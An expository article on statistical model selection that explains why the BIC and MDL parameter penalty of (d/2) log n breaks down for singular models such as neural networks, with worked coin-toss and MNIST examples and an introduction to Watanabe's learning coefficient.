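# Why BIC and MDL Parameter Penalties Fail for Deep Networks

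## What BIC and MDL assume when they charge for parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the minimum description length principle (MDL) are methods of model selection, which means choosing among statistical models of different sizes for the same data. A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, fits at least as well as any smaller model it contains, so choosing by fit alone always favors the largest candidate. To correct for this, BIC and the best-known MDL formula subtract a penalty of (d/2) log n from the fit of a model with d parameters to n observations. Both date to 1978, when Gideon Schwarz, a statistician at the Hebrew University, derived the penalty from Bayesian probability and Jorma Rissanen derived it from data compression.

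Deep neural networks are also models in this sense. A network is a long chain of simple computations, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters, called weights, until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, often more than there are examples, and many of them still predict unseen examples well. The penalty (d/2) log n makes nearly all of them look far too complex for their data. But its derivation relies on a few approximations that require conditions deep networks violate.

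### Likelihood, evidence and information

Take a coin with an unknown probability p of heads. The set of all such coins, one for each p between 0 and 1, is a model with one parameter, which statisticians call the Bernoulli model. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 600 heads. The likelihood of a value of p is the probability that this value gives to the tosses that actually came up, here p^600 × (1 − p)^400. The value that makes it largest is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and for the coin that is simply the observed frequency, 0.6. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product over observations into a sum. At p = 0.6 the log-likelihood is −673.0 and at p = 0.5 it is −693.1. (Logarithms here are natural ones, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

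The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over data drawn from q. This is the average log-probability lost per observation by using p when q is right. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Treating a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads as fair loses an average of 0.0201 nats per toss, which adds up to the gap of 20.1 nats over a thousand tosses.

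The Fisher information I(θ) measures the same loss for very small changes of a parameter. Moving from θ to θ + δ adds a loss of about ½ I(θ) δ² per observation. As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, the distribution changes slowly with the parameter where I(θ) is small. For the coin, I(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01, so shifting p by 0.001 adds about 25 times as much loss at p = 0.01. With d parameters, I becomes a d × d matrix and the loss becomes ½ δᵀIδ. Every small move in parameter space changes the distribution if this matrix is invertible, but if it is not, a small move in at least one direction adds no loss to second order.

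Bayesian statistics adds a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that one fixes before seeing the data. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

p(data) = ∫ p(data | θ) w(θ) dθ

If the candidate models are equally probable beforehand, Bayesian model choice selects the one with the largest evidence, as Drton and Plummer (2013) explain in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior density w(θ), where θ denotes all d parameters. This average already penalizes size, because a large model has to spread its prior over many parameter values, most of which fit the data badly and lower the average. BIC's penalty estimates the size of this reduction.

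### From the evidence to (d/2) log n

The log-likelihood is a sum of n terms, so a parameter value that fits worse than the best one by a fixed ε per observation has a likelihood smaller by a factor of about e^(−nε). With enough data, the integrand is negligible except close to the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂.

Close to θ̂, a quadratic can stand in for the log-likelihood. The first derivatives vanish there because θ̂ is a maximum. The second derivatives collect one contribution from each observation and add up to about −n times the Fisher matrix:

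log p(data | θ) ≈ log p(data | θ̂) − (n/2) (θ − θ̂)ᵀ I (θ − θ̂)

The prior hardly varies over such a small region, so we can treat it as the constant w(θ̂). The rest of the integrand is an unnormalized d-dimensional Gaussian, which integrates to exactly (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det I. The peak is about 1/√n wide in each of d directions, so its volume shrinks as n^(−d/2).

Taking logarithms gives

log p(data) ≈ log p(data | θ̂) − (d/2) log n + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det I + log w(θ̂)

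Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, keeps all these terms in view before letting n grow. Only the first two depend on n in any important way. The other three are O(1), which means that they stay bounded as n grows, and BIC drops them:

BIC = log p(data | θ̂) − (d/2) log n

Software often reports −2 times this quantity, so that smaller is better.

BIC gives sensible results for the coin. A fair coin has no free parameter and a coin with unknown p has one, so for 1,000 tosses BIC penalizes the second model by ½ log 1,000, or 3.45 nats. With 600 heads, fitting p improves the log-likelihood by 20.1 nats, so BIC selects the model with unknown p. With 520 heads, the improvement is only 0.8 nats, so BIC selects the fair coin.

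*Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) proves its result only for independent observations from an exponential family (a class that includes the Bernoulli, normal and Poisson distributions) and for competing models that are flat, lower-dimensional slices of a single parameter space. In that setting the matrix of second derivatives is the covariance matrix of a summary of the data, so it is positive definite and the log-likelihood has a single peak. Schwarz bounds the log-likelihood between two quadratics and derives a penalty of ½ log n per parameter, with a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Each use of the formula outside this setting needs its own justification. Lanterman reports a referee's complaint that users tend to go straight to the plug-in formula without checking any of the conditions. That complaint applies to anyone who counts the weights of a network and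 multiplies by ½ log n.

BIC is consistent for a wide range of problems, meaning that whenever some of the candidate models contain the distribution that generated the data, the probability that BIC picks the smallest such model tends to one as n grows. This is a common defence of BIC, but Drton and Plummer point out that many other penalties are also consistent, and that these need not involve log n. Consistency therefore cannot justify a penalty of exactly (d/2) log n. The only reason for that penalty is that the log evidence is lower than the maximized log-likelihood by about this amount, when that approximation holds.

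### The same charge from data compression

MDL instead aims to describe the data in as few symbols as possible. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the basic rule of choosing the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the length of a description of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when described using the hypothesis.

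Every probability distribution p has a code that gives outcome x a length of −log p(x), up to rounding, and every uniquely decodable code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. L(D | H) is therefore the negative log-likelihood. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average excess length per observation when the sender uses the code for the wrong distribution, an interpretation that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses throughout.

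Maximum likelihood gives the shortest description of the data if the receiver already knows the parameters. The receiver doesn't, so the sender must transmit them too. In a two-part code, the sender first names a point on an agreed grid in parameter space, then sends the data using the code for that point. A finer grid has more points and so needs longer names, but a coarser grid means rounding θ̂ further, and rounding by δ lengthens the data part by about ½ n I δ². For a single parameter, the total length is −log δ + ½ n I δ² plus a constant, which is smallest at δ = 1/√(nI). The grid spacing should therefore be about 1/√n, so one parameter adds ½ log n plus a constant to the description, and d parameters add (d/2) log n plus a constant.

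The coin example shows where the factor of one half comes from. A thousand tosses can produce 1,001 different frequencies, and naming one of them exactly takes 6.9 nats. But a thousand tosses are too few to distinguish a coin with p = 0.600 from one with p = 0.601. A grid of about 32 points is therefore enough, and naming one of those takes 3.5 nats. Roughly, only the first half of each parameter's digits is worth sending. Urdshals and colleagues express the same precision as a tolerance of order 1/n in Kullback–Leibler divergence, since a finer grid would separate distributions that n observations cannot reliably tell apart.

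Rissanen's 1996 version of MDL avoids the grid, which is clumsy and whose choice is open to dispute. Ideally, the sender would have a code that gives every possible data set x a code length of −log p(x | θ̂(x)), the length under the parameters that fit x best. No such code exists, because the maximized likelihoods of all possible data sets add up to more than 1. The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code, which Shtarkov introduced in 1987, divides each maximized likelihood by their sum. Every data set's code length then exceeds the ideal by the logarithm of that sum, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. This excess is the model's parametric complexity. Grünwald interprets it as a count of distinguishable distributions. For a model that contains M distributions, it tends to log M as n grows.

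For a smooth model with d parameters the count is infinite, but Rissanen found its behaviour for large n:

complexity = (d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ + o(1)

where o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as n grows. The integral is the volume of the model in units that Fisher information sets, so a region where the distribution changes quickly counts for more. Dowty (2018), in *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity*, traces the expansion to Clarke and Barron as well as Rissanen, and notes that all of them in effect confined θ̂ to a closed and bounded region, because the full complexity is often infinite. For the coin the integral equals π, and the cost comes to ½ log(πn/2), the value in *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023). On 1,000 tosses that is 3.68 nats against BIC's 3.45.

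The volume term matters more in other cases. Grünwald describes an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt compared two laws from psychophysics, Stevens' and Fechner's, each with two free parameters. They drew many samples of four observations from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample, yet Stevens' law fitted better in 67 percent of the trials. BIC penalizes the two laws equally, while NML penalizes Stevens' law more because it can fit more data patterns.

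The MDL principle is not equivalent to a parameter count, although the two often share a name. Grünwald complains that many authors use "MDL criterion" for the formula with (d/2) log n, which is just BIC, but adds that they have a good excuse, since Rissanen did so in early work. The principle is to minimize the total description length, and the formula gives that length for large n when the model is well behaved. Grünwald and Roos (2019) report in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the Bayesian, two-part and NML codes all have this length for "sufficiently regular" models. The prequential code, which encodes each data point using a model trained only on the earlier ones, also has this length, but in a weaker, average sense. The sufficiently regular models are essentially exponential families and curved exponential families, with corresponding results for linear and generalized linear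 regression. They do not include neural networks. The principle can also be applied without the formula. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) scores a network by the length of an explicit encoding of it plus its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is already the code length of the data.

### The conditions, and the step each one supports

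The quadratic step needs a regular model, meaning one that is identifiable (different parameter values always give different distributions) and has an invertible Fisher matrix. Models that violate these conditions are singular. Suppose a whole curve of parameter values gives the same distribution. The likelihood is then constant along the curve, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction and its determinant is zero. The Gaussian integral has √det I in the denominator, so it is infinite. Drton and Plummer describe this as the key obstruction to BIC, since the evidence may no longer have any connection with a Gaussian integral. MDL has the same problem, because many points on a grid in parameter space now represent one distribution and the sender wastes bits distinguishing between them. Urdshals and colleagues state that classical MDL assumes regular models and that this assumption is invalid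 for neural networks.

Schwarz's expansion does not require realizability, the condition that the data come from the model, because it holds for a fixed summary of the data, whatever produced them. Outside exponential families, realizability supports replacing the observed curvature at θ̂ with the Fisher matrix, which is an average taken under the model. If that replacement fails, the Bayesian and NML code lengths can differ by an amount that never vanishes, but Grünwald puts the difference at O(1), so the (d/2) log n term remains. Consistency also needs realizability to be meaningful, since there is no true model to find if all the models are wrong. Grünwald knows of no general proof of the prequential code's (d/2) log n term that doesn't assume realizability.

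Both concentration and the dropping of three of the five terms require d to stay fixed as n grows. The dropped terms are O(1), meaning bounded in n, but they need not be small. Two of them, (d/2) log 2π and ½ log det I, typically grow in proportion to d. Foster and Stine, whose result Grünwald reports, showed that Rissanen's expansion is in general valid only if d is much smaller than n. As d approaches n, each additional parameter adds far less than ½ log n to the NML complexity, so BIC's penalty is too large even for regular models.

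The last main condition is that the fitted weights are the maximum-likelihood estimate. The first derivatives are then zero, so the expansion has no linear term, and the first term of BIC measures the best fit the model can achieve. Lanterman instead expands around the peak of likelihood times prior, which works equally well because it is also a maximum and the two peaks converge as n grows. If the weights are on a slope rather than at either peak, the expansion keeps a linear term and the formula uses a worse fit.

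Some smaller conditions also apply. The prior must be smooth and positive near θ̂, and the estimate must stay away from the edge of the parameter space. For the coin, this rules out data whose frequency of heads drifts towards 0 or 1. The simplest derivations also assume that the n observations are independent.

### A million weights and 60,000 images

A small image classifier shows how badly the parameter penalty can fail. Suppose a network with d = 1,000,000 weights learns to sort images into ten classes from n = 60,000 labelled examples, the size of the standard MNIST training set of handwritten digits. Only the labels need coding, because every candidate model would use the same number of bits for the images. As Grünwald explains for classification in general, those bits cancel in the comparison.

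Without a model, each of the ten labels is equally likely, so each example's label takes log 10, or 2.303 nats, to encode. Encoding all 60,000 labels takes about 138,000 nats. This is the score for uniform random guessing, which has no parameters and therefore no penalty.

Now suppose the network gives probability 1 to the correct label of every image. Its log-likelihood is zero, the best possible, and sending the labels takes no further nats. The BIC penalty is 500,000 × log 60,000, or about 5.5 million nats, which is forty times the number needed to send the labels with no model. Guessing therefore scores about 5.4 million nats better than this network, and if BIC were a fair estimate of the evidence, the odds in favour of guessing would be e raised to that power. Yet networks of this size label about 99 percent of new handwritten digits correctly, while guessing gets 10 percent.

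The break-even point is about 25,000 weights. Above that number, no classifier can score better than guessing on these labels, because even a perfect fit saves at most 138,000 nats. Using Rissanen's log(n/2π) in place of log n only reduces the penalty to 4.6 million nats, before adding the volume term. The difference between the two penalties is (d/2) log 2π, one of the terms that BIC drops as negligible. Here it is 919,000 nats, more than six times the code length of all the labels under guessing.

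## Many weight settings give the same network

The penalty for the classifier with a million weights was 5.5 nats per weight. That penalty assumes that every weight setting gives a different classifier, so that the data can determine each weight to a precision of about 1/√n. But in a neural network, many weight settings compute exactly the same function, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

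Networks with one hidden layer are enough to show how this happens. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve φ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the M units plus a constant:

f(x) = v₁ φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_M φ(w_M·x + b_M) + c

The w's are incoming weights and the v's are outgoing weights. Two common activation functions are tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise. The network becomes a statistical model if f(x) is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weight settings is then half the average squared difference between their outputs, so settings that compute the same function define the same distribution.

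### Finitely many copies

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's output. Neither does reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its weights, because −v tanh(−w·x − b) equals v tanh(w·x + b). A tanh network with one hidden layer of M units therefore has 2^M × M! weight settings for the same function, where 2^M is the number of sign choices and M! is the number of ways to order the units.

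These copies have little effect on BIC. If the best setting is an isolated point, the likelihood has an identical peak at each copy. The quadratic approximation works at each peak, and if the prior is also the same at each copy, the evidence is 2^M × M! times the contribution of one peak. This raises the log evidence by log(2^M × M!), which does not depend on n and is 433 nats for 100 tanh units. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, a network of that size for the handwritten digits has 79,510 weights and a BIC penalty of about 437,000 nats, a thousand times as much. An MDL sender can shorten the message by the same 433 nats by agreeing with the receiver to list the units in order of bias, with one sign fixed for each unit.

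### Flat directions

Rescaling a ReLU unit is a more serious problem. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so the equivalent weight settings form a continuous curve.

The smallest case has one input and two weights, f(x) = v ReLU(wx) with w positive. This equals vw ReLU(x), so only the product θ = vw matters, and the settings (w, v) = (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) are the same model. For standard normal inputs the Fisher matrix is

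I(w, v) = ½ × [ v²  vw ; vw  w² ]

Its determinant is zero at every point. At (1, 1) its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 points in the direction of raising w and lowering v by the same amount.

The zero eigenvalue makes the Gaussian integral behind BIC infinite, although the evidence itself is finite because the prior has total mass 1. The Gaussian approximation assumes that the likelihood has a peak that narrows in every direction as n grows, but this likelihood has a ridge that gets narrower without getting shorter. If the true θ is not zero, the evidence equals that of a model whose only parameter is θ. The log evidence is therefore about ½ log n below the maximum log-likelihood, whereas BIC counts two weights and subtracts log n.

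Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks of any depth. For any hidden unit, if you multiply each incoming weight and the bias by the output's derivative with respect to it and add the products, the total equals the corresponding sum over the outgoing weights. The derivatives are therefore linearly dependent, and the Fisher matrix is singular, whenever at least one hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias.

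This also breaks Rissanen's formula. Its volume term is the logarithm of ∫ √det I(θ) dθ, which is minus infinity if the determinant is zero everywhere. Read literally, the formula then gives any ReLU network a complexity of minus infinity. By contrast, the two-weight example is a regular one-parameter model when written in terms of θ, and with θ between −10 and 10 and n = 1,000, the same formula gives it a complexity of about 5.2 nats. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, point out that for deep networks the integral may instead diverge, and that versions of MDL with a separate log-determinant term leave that term undefined.

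Murfet and colleagues also used the Gaussian approximation for the posterior distribution of the weights in the last one or two layers of small networks. When they trained on the full data set, its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the alternatives. The two-layer approximation was numerically unstable because of the singular matrix. But the last-layer approximation, which they had expected to be sound, also did badly, so singularity cannot fully explain those results.

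The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists several other architectures with larger families of equivalent settings. If there is no activation function between two layers, one can insert any invertible matrix and cancel it with its inverse, which gives h² flat directions for h hidden units. If the activation function only rescales the whole vector of unit values according to its length, one can apply any rotation before it and undo the rotation after it.

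All these symmetries are present whatever function the network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) separates them from symmetries that appear only when the network has more units than its function needs. The simplest example is a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, since its incoming weights and bias can then take any values without affecting the output. In the digit network, each such unit has 785 parameters that no amount of data could determine, yet BIC adds a penalty of 4,300 nats for them. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero outputs a constant, so changing c can offset changes to its bias or outgoing weights. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

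### The prior never washes out

Bayesian estimates usually depend less on the prior as data accumulate, but not along a flat direction, where changing the weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The ratio of the posterior densities at two weight settings is the ratio of their likelihoods times the ratio of their prior densities. If both settings give the same function, their likelihoods are equal for every data set, so the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio for any n.

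Suppose the true θ is 1 in the two-weight example and the prior makes w and v independent standard normals. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on the curve vw = 1 but stays spread out along it, with about two thirds of its mass where |w| is between 0.65 and 1.53. This spread is nearly the same after a thousand observations as after a billion, whereas BIC's approximation assumes that the range of w shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

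*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyzes this for duplicate ReLU units. Rügamer sets rescaling aside because the usual penalty on squared weights has a single minimum on each rescaling curve. That determines which weights optimization would favor, but a posterior under a fixed prior still spreads along the curve, as in the example. The penalty also doesn't remove the freedom to split a unit. One unit with weights (w, v) can be replaced by two with weights √a (w, v) and √(1−a) (w, v), for any a between 0 and 1. The two outputs add up to the original output and the squared weights add up to the original total, so neither the fit nor the penalty depends on a.

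For five inputs, Rügamer's formula gives the share a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 0.19, regardless of n. To check such results, Rügamer generated data from a network with five hidden units and sampled the posteriors of networks with 5 to 40 units, using from 64 to 16,384 observations. The sampled shares closely followed the predicted distribution throughout. Networks with exactly five units had no spare units, so nothing was split. As these networks' predictions converged to the true function, the overall variance of their weights still stayed constant because of the permuted copies.

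### Where the families cross

Replacing d with the number of non-flat directions would account for flat directions if that number were the same everywhere in weight space, but in networks it varies from point to point.

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, begin with a single tanh unit, f(x) = v tanh(w·x). With one input, the unit has two weights, and its output is zero for all x when either v = 0 or w = 0. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The Fisher matrix has rank 2 away from the lines and rank 1 on them, except at the crossing, where every entry is zero and the rank is 0. Sun and Nielsen call this rank the local dimensionality of the model, which here varies with the weights.

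Near the origin, the divergence from the zero function is about ½ v²w² for standard normal inputs. This fourth-order function is zero along the lines v = 0 and w = 0 but increases along the diagonals. Its quadratic approximation at the origin is identically zero, and no Gaussian, with or without flat directions, has the right shape. The evidence still decreases at a well-defined rate, which the learning coefficient measures in place of d/2.

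Merging all equivalent settings into one point does not help. Amari and colleagues did this and found that the two lines collapse to a single point where two otherwise smooth pieces of the model meet. Maximum-likelihood estimates of the weights do not follow a normal distribution there, even for very large n. BIC, the asymptotic form of MDL, and AIC, another standard criterion for model selection, all assume this normal distribution, so Amari and colleagues conclude that these criteria are invalid for such models.

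### When the Fisher matrix is invertible

For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, there is an exact answer to the question of which settings are singular. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), is tanh after shifting and rescaling. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, needed the inverse of the Fisher matrix to choose informative training examples, and showed that, if the input density is continuous and positive everywhere, the matrix is singular exactly when at least one of these holds:

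- some hidden unit has only zero incoming weights;
- some hidden unit has only zero outgoing weights;
- two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same up to an overall sign.

A network free of all three is irreducible, meaning that one cannot delete or merge any unit without changing the function. Fukumizu proves that these are the only cases by extending the derivatives of the output to complex inputs, where each sigmoid becomes infinite at certain points. Units that differ in the required way become infinite at different points, so their derivatives cannot cancel. Deleting or merging the redundant units makes the matrix invertible again.

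When a tanh or sigmoid network has more hidden units than it needs to represent the true function, every weight setting that matches the function is reducible. We can't ignore this case in model selection, because the number of units needed is unknown. The posterior then concentrates on reducible settings, even though a weight setting drawn at random is irreducible with probability 1. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, notes that the Fisher matrix is singular as soon as one overestimates the number of hidden units.

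BIC's Gaussian approximation is also poor near reducible settings at realistic sample sizes. In the earlier example, v tanh(wx), the setting w = 1 and v = 0.01 is irreducible, but the Fisher information about w is only about 0.00001. With 60,000 observations, the Gaussian therefore has a width of at least 1.2 in w. The log-likelihood is far from quadratic over a range that wide, which includes w = 0. Narrowing the Gaussian to a width of 0.1 would take about nine million observations.

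BIC can still choose the right number of units in some networks. Rynkiewicz proved that criteria like BIC are consistent for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise if the weights stay within a suitable bounded set. Under these conditions, unnecessary units improve the maximized log-likelihood by an amount that stays bounded as n grows, so a penalty that grows with n eventually outweighs it. Like other consistency results, this one also holds for penalties other than (d/2) log n.

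### What non-identifiability makes possible

Statisticians usually regard non-identifiability as a defect. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) connects it to an ability that ordinary smooth models lack. The paper's two theorems concern the fit that minimizes mean squared error over an entire population, as if n were infinite.

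The theorem about networks applies whenever the inputs X have a probability density and knowing X reduces the variance of the outcome Y at all. A network with at least one hidden layer, a linear output and a tanh-like activation function can then predict Y better than the constant prediction E[Y]. ReLU networks can too, if the last hidden layer has at least two units. The proof finds a plane through the input space such that Y has a different mean on each side. A steep hidden unit approximates a step across this plane, and the outgoing weight and constant set the predictions on the two sides to those means.

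The theorem about smooth models is a partial converse. Suppose a smooth model with d parameters contains a constant function, has an invertible Fisher matrix there, and has no distant settings that give nearly the same function. Under mild further conditions, there is a non-constant function g such that the model's best fit to Y = g(X) is the constant, even though X determines Y exactly. Chatterjee and Sudijono build g by adding to the constant a small function that is uncorrelated with the model's derivative in each of the d parameters. No small change of the parameters then reduces the error, and no distant setting does either, because distant settings give functions too far from the constant to fit g better.

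Their example compares logistic regression with a network of one hidden unit:

logistic: σ(α + βx)  
one unit: γ + δ σ(α + βx)

where σ is the sigmoid. Let x be standard normal and let Y be 1 with probability 0.51 when x is further than 0.674 from zero, and with probability 0.49 otherwise. Each case covers half the population, so Y has mean ½. Logistic regression can only predict a probability that rises or falls steadily with x, while this relation is symmetric about zero. Its best fit has α = β = 0 and predicts ½ for everyone. The one-unit network can make σ very steep at x = 0.674 and predict about 0.51 to the right and 0.497 to the left. That captures about a third of the variance that x explains.

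The difference comes from the constant function ½. Logistic regression produces it at only one setting, and from there it can change the prediction only by adding a constant or a multiple of x. The network produces it whenever δ = 0 and γ = ½, for every α and β. From each of those settings, it can add a small step at a different place, and no non-constant function is uncorrelated with all the steps. The freedom in α and β also makes the Fisher matrix singular, because the output does not depend on them when δ = 0.

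These theorems show that a network's redundant settings are connected to what it can represent, which matters for attempts to remove those settings. They do not cover how well training works or how large the improvement is, and they do not show that every non-identifiable model has this ability.

### Removing the symmetries

A natural objection is that the redundancy is in the notation, not the model. If several weight settings give the same function, one could pick one setting for each function, count the remaining parameters, and apply BIC as before.

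BIC's parameter count can be right when the symmetries are finite. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) proved in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that the functions of irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer form a smooth surface whose dimension is the full number of weights, d. Each function on this surface has exactly one weight setting, up to permutations and sign flips of the hidden units. If the true function is on the surface, and the sample size n is large enough to distinguish it clearly from the functions of reducible networks, d is the right count and BIC's quadratic approximation is sound.

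ReLU rescaling can also be removed by requiring the incoming weights of each hidden unit to have length 1, which eliminates one parameter per unit. This makes the Fisher matrix invertible at typical settings but hardly changes the penalty, since the parameter count of a digit network with 100 ReLU units falls only from 79,510 to 79,410. Murfet and colleagues stress that rescaling is only one source of degeneracy in ReLU networks, and that the others have a much larger effect.

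This repair does not work for redundant units, because the set of functions itself has singular points. For example, a network with two inputs, one hidden unit without an activation function and two outputs has four weights, and its functions are the 2 × 2 matrices with entries p, q, r, s for which ps = qr. Removing the rescaling leaves three parameters, which is the correct number nearly everywhere. But this set of matrices is a cone with its tip at the zero matrix, and no smooth system of three coordinates covers the neighbourhood of the tip. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) study deep networks whose activation function is a generic polynomial of high degree. They prove that almost every function has only finitely many weight settings, but that the functions of networks with inactive units are, under conditions on the layer widths, singular points of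 the function space. They add that a singular point can occur without a singular Fisher matrix, and vice versa. Sun and Nielsen warn that coordinates separating the flat directions from the rest may exist at a single point without extending to any neighbourhood of it.

The theorems of Chatterjee and Sudijono lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a smooth, identifiable parameterization of all the functions of a tanh network, with any finite number of parameters, met the conditions of their theorem about smooth models. Then there would be a non-constant relation from which the network could learn nothing, which their theorem about networks rules out. So at least one of those conditions must fail at the constant functions, however the model is parameterized. A network should settle on a constant function when the inputs carry no information about the outcome, and this is the simplest case that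 a complexity penalty has to get right.

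## The penalty that replaces half the parameter count

Around the year 2000, Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, used tools from algebraic geometry to find how fast the evidence of a singular model falls as data accumulate. The theory that grew out of this result is now known as singular learning theory. Suppose the n observations are independent and come from a distribution that the model contains, and let w₀ be a weight setting that gives this distribution. Then

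log p(data) = log p(data | w₀) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The learning coefficient λ replaces BIC's d/2, and m is the multiplicity of λ. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) states the formula and its conditions. The log log n term is new but small, since log log n is only 1.9 at n = 1,000 and 2.4 at n = 60,000. The O(1) remainder is random, but its typical size does not grow with n.

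BIC's penalty is the special case λ = d/2 and m = 1. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) recalls that these values hold in a regular model if the true weight setting lies inside the parameter space and has positive prior density. Drton and Plummer note that, for any smooth prior that is positive everywhere, λ is a rational number no larger than d/2 and m is a whole number from 1 to d.

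Watanabe also assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region and that the log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of them, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Tanh networks meet the analyticity condition, but ReLU networks in general do not because ReLU has a corner at zero, so they need separate treatment.

### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights w. Apart from random fluctuations, the evidence equals the likelihood at w₀ multiplied by

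∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior density. The exponential is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to zero where K(w) is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), where V(ε) is the prior probability of all the weight settings with K(w) < ε. For small ε, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). Setting ε = 1/n and taking logarithms gives −λ log n + (m − 1) log log n.

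λ measures how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance ε falls. In a regular model, this set is an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. In the two-weight ReLU model, the set narrows only across the curve vw = 1, so λ = ½. More generally, if K is a sum of squares in d′ directions and flat in the rest, λ = d′/2. Murfet and colleagues argue that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters, even when it is not a whole number.

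Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, define an effective dimension in nearly the same way, using the prior probability of the distributions whose divergence from the truth is at most 1/n.

The evidence of a linear model has an exact formula, so the size of BIC's error is easy to check. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao proves that BIC's penalty in such models is too large by (d/2 − λ) log n. In rank-r regression, λ = r/2 however many coefficients the model has. Rao also studies a model that builds its predictions from a dictionary of vectors. Adding vectors that don't enlarge the dictionary's span raises the BIC penalty but leaves the leading penalty in the evidence unchanged.

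Where K is not a sum of squares, mathematicians find λ by changing coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees coordinates in which K is locally a product of powers. If a coordinate u enters K as u^(2k) and the volume element as u^h, its ratio is (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point. For a regular model, one can use the distance r from the true parameter as a coordinate. K is then proportional to r² and the volume element to r^(d−1), so the ratio is d/2.

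Watanabe analyzes a small neural network with three parameters, for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bt − 1) turns K into a²b⁴(1 + t²) and multiplies the volume element by |a|b². The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = ¾ for b. No other choice of coordinates gives a smaller ratio, so λ is ¾, half the 3/2 that BIC uses.

### One tanh unit fitted to pure noise

The simplest neural example is a single hidden unit, y = a tanh(bx) + noise, where the noise is standard normal and x is uniform between 0 and 1. The prior is uniform, with a and b also between 0 and 1. Suppose the data are pure noise, so that the true function is zero. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) takes this case from a textbook by Watanabe. The divergence is

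K(a, b) = ½ a²b² K₀(b)

where K₀(b) is the average of (tanh(bx)/b)² over x. This factor stays between 0.24 and 0.33, so it has no effect on the rate at which volume shrinks, and K behaves like a²b².

In the unit square, a²b² < ε wherever ab < √ε. This region lies along the sides a = 0 and b = 0, and its area is √ε (1 + log(1/√ε)). The area is 0.33 at ε = 0.01 and 0.056 at ε = 0.0001, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks it only by a factor of about 6. In a regular model with two parameters, the same change would shrink it by a factor of 100. The √ε gives λ = ½, and the extra logarithm gives m = 2. The coordinate rule gives the same values, because a and b each have the ratio ½ and the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

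*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines the learning coefficient λ at a point as the value of s below which K^(−s) has a finite integral nearby. The integral of (ab)^(−2s) near the origin is finite only if 2s < 1, so this check also gives λ = ½.

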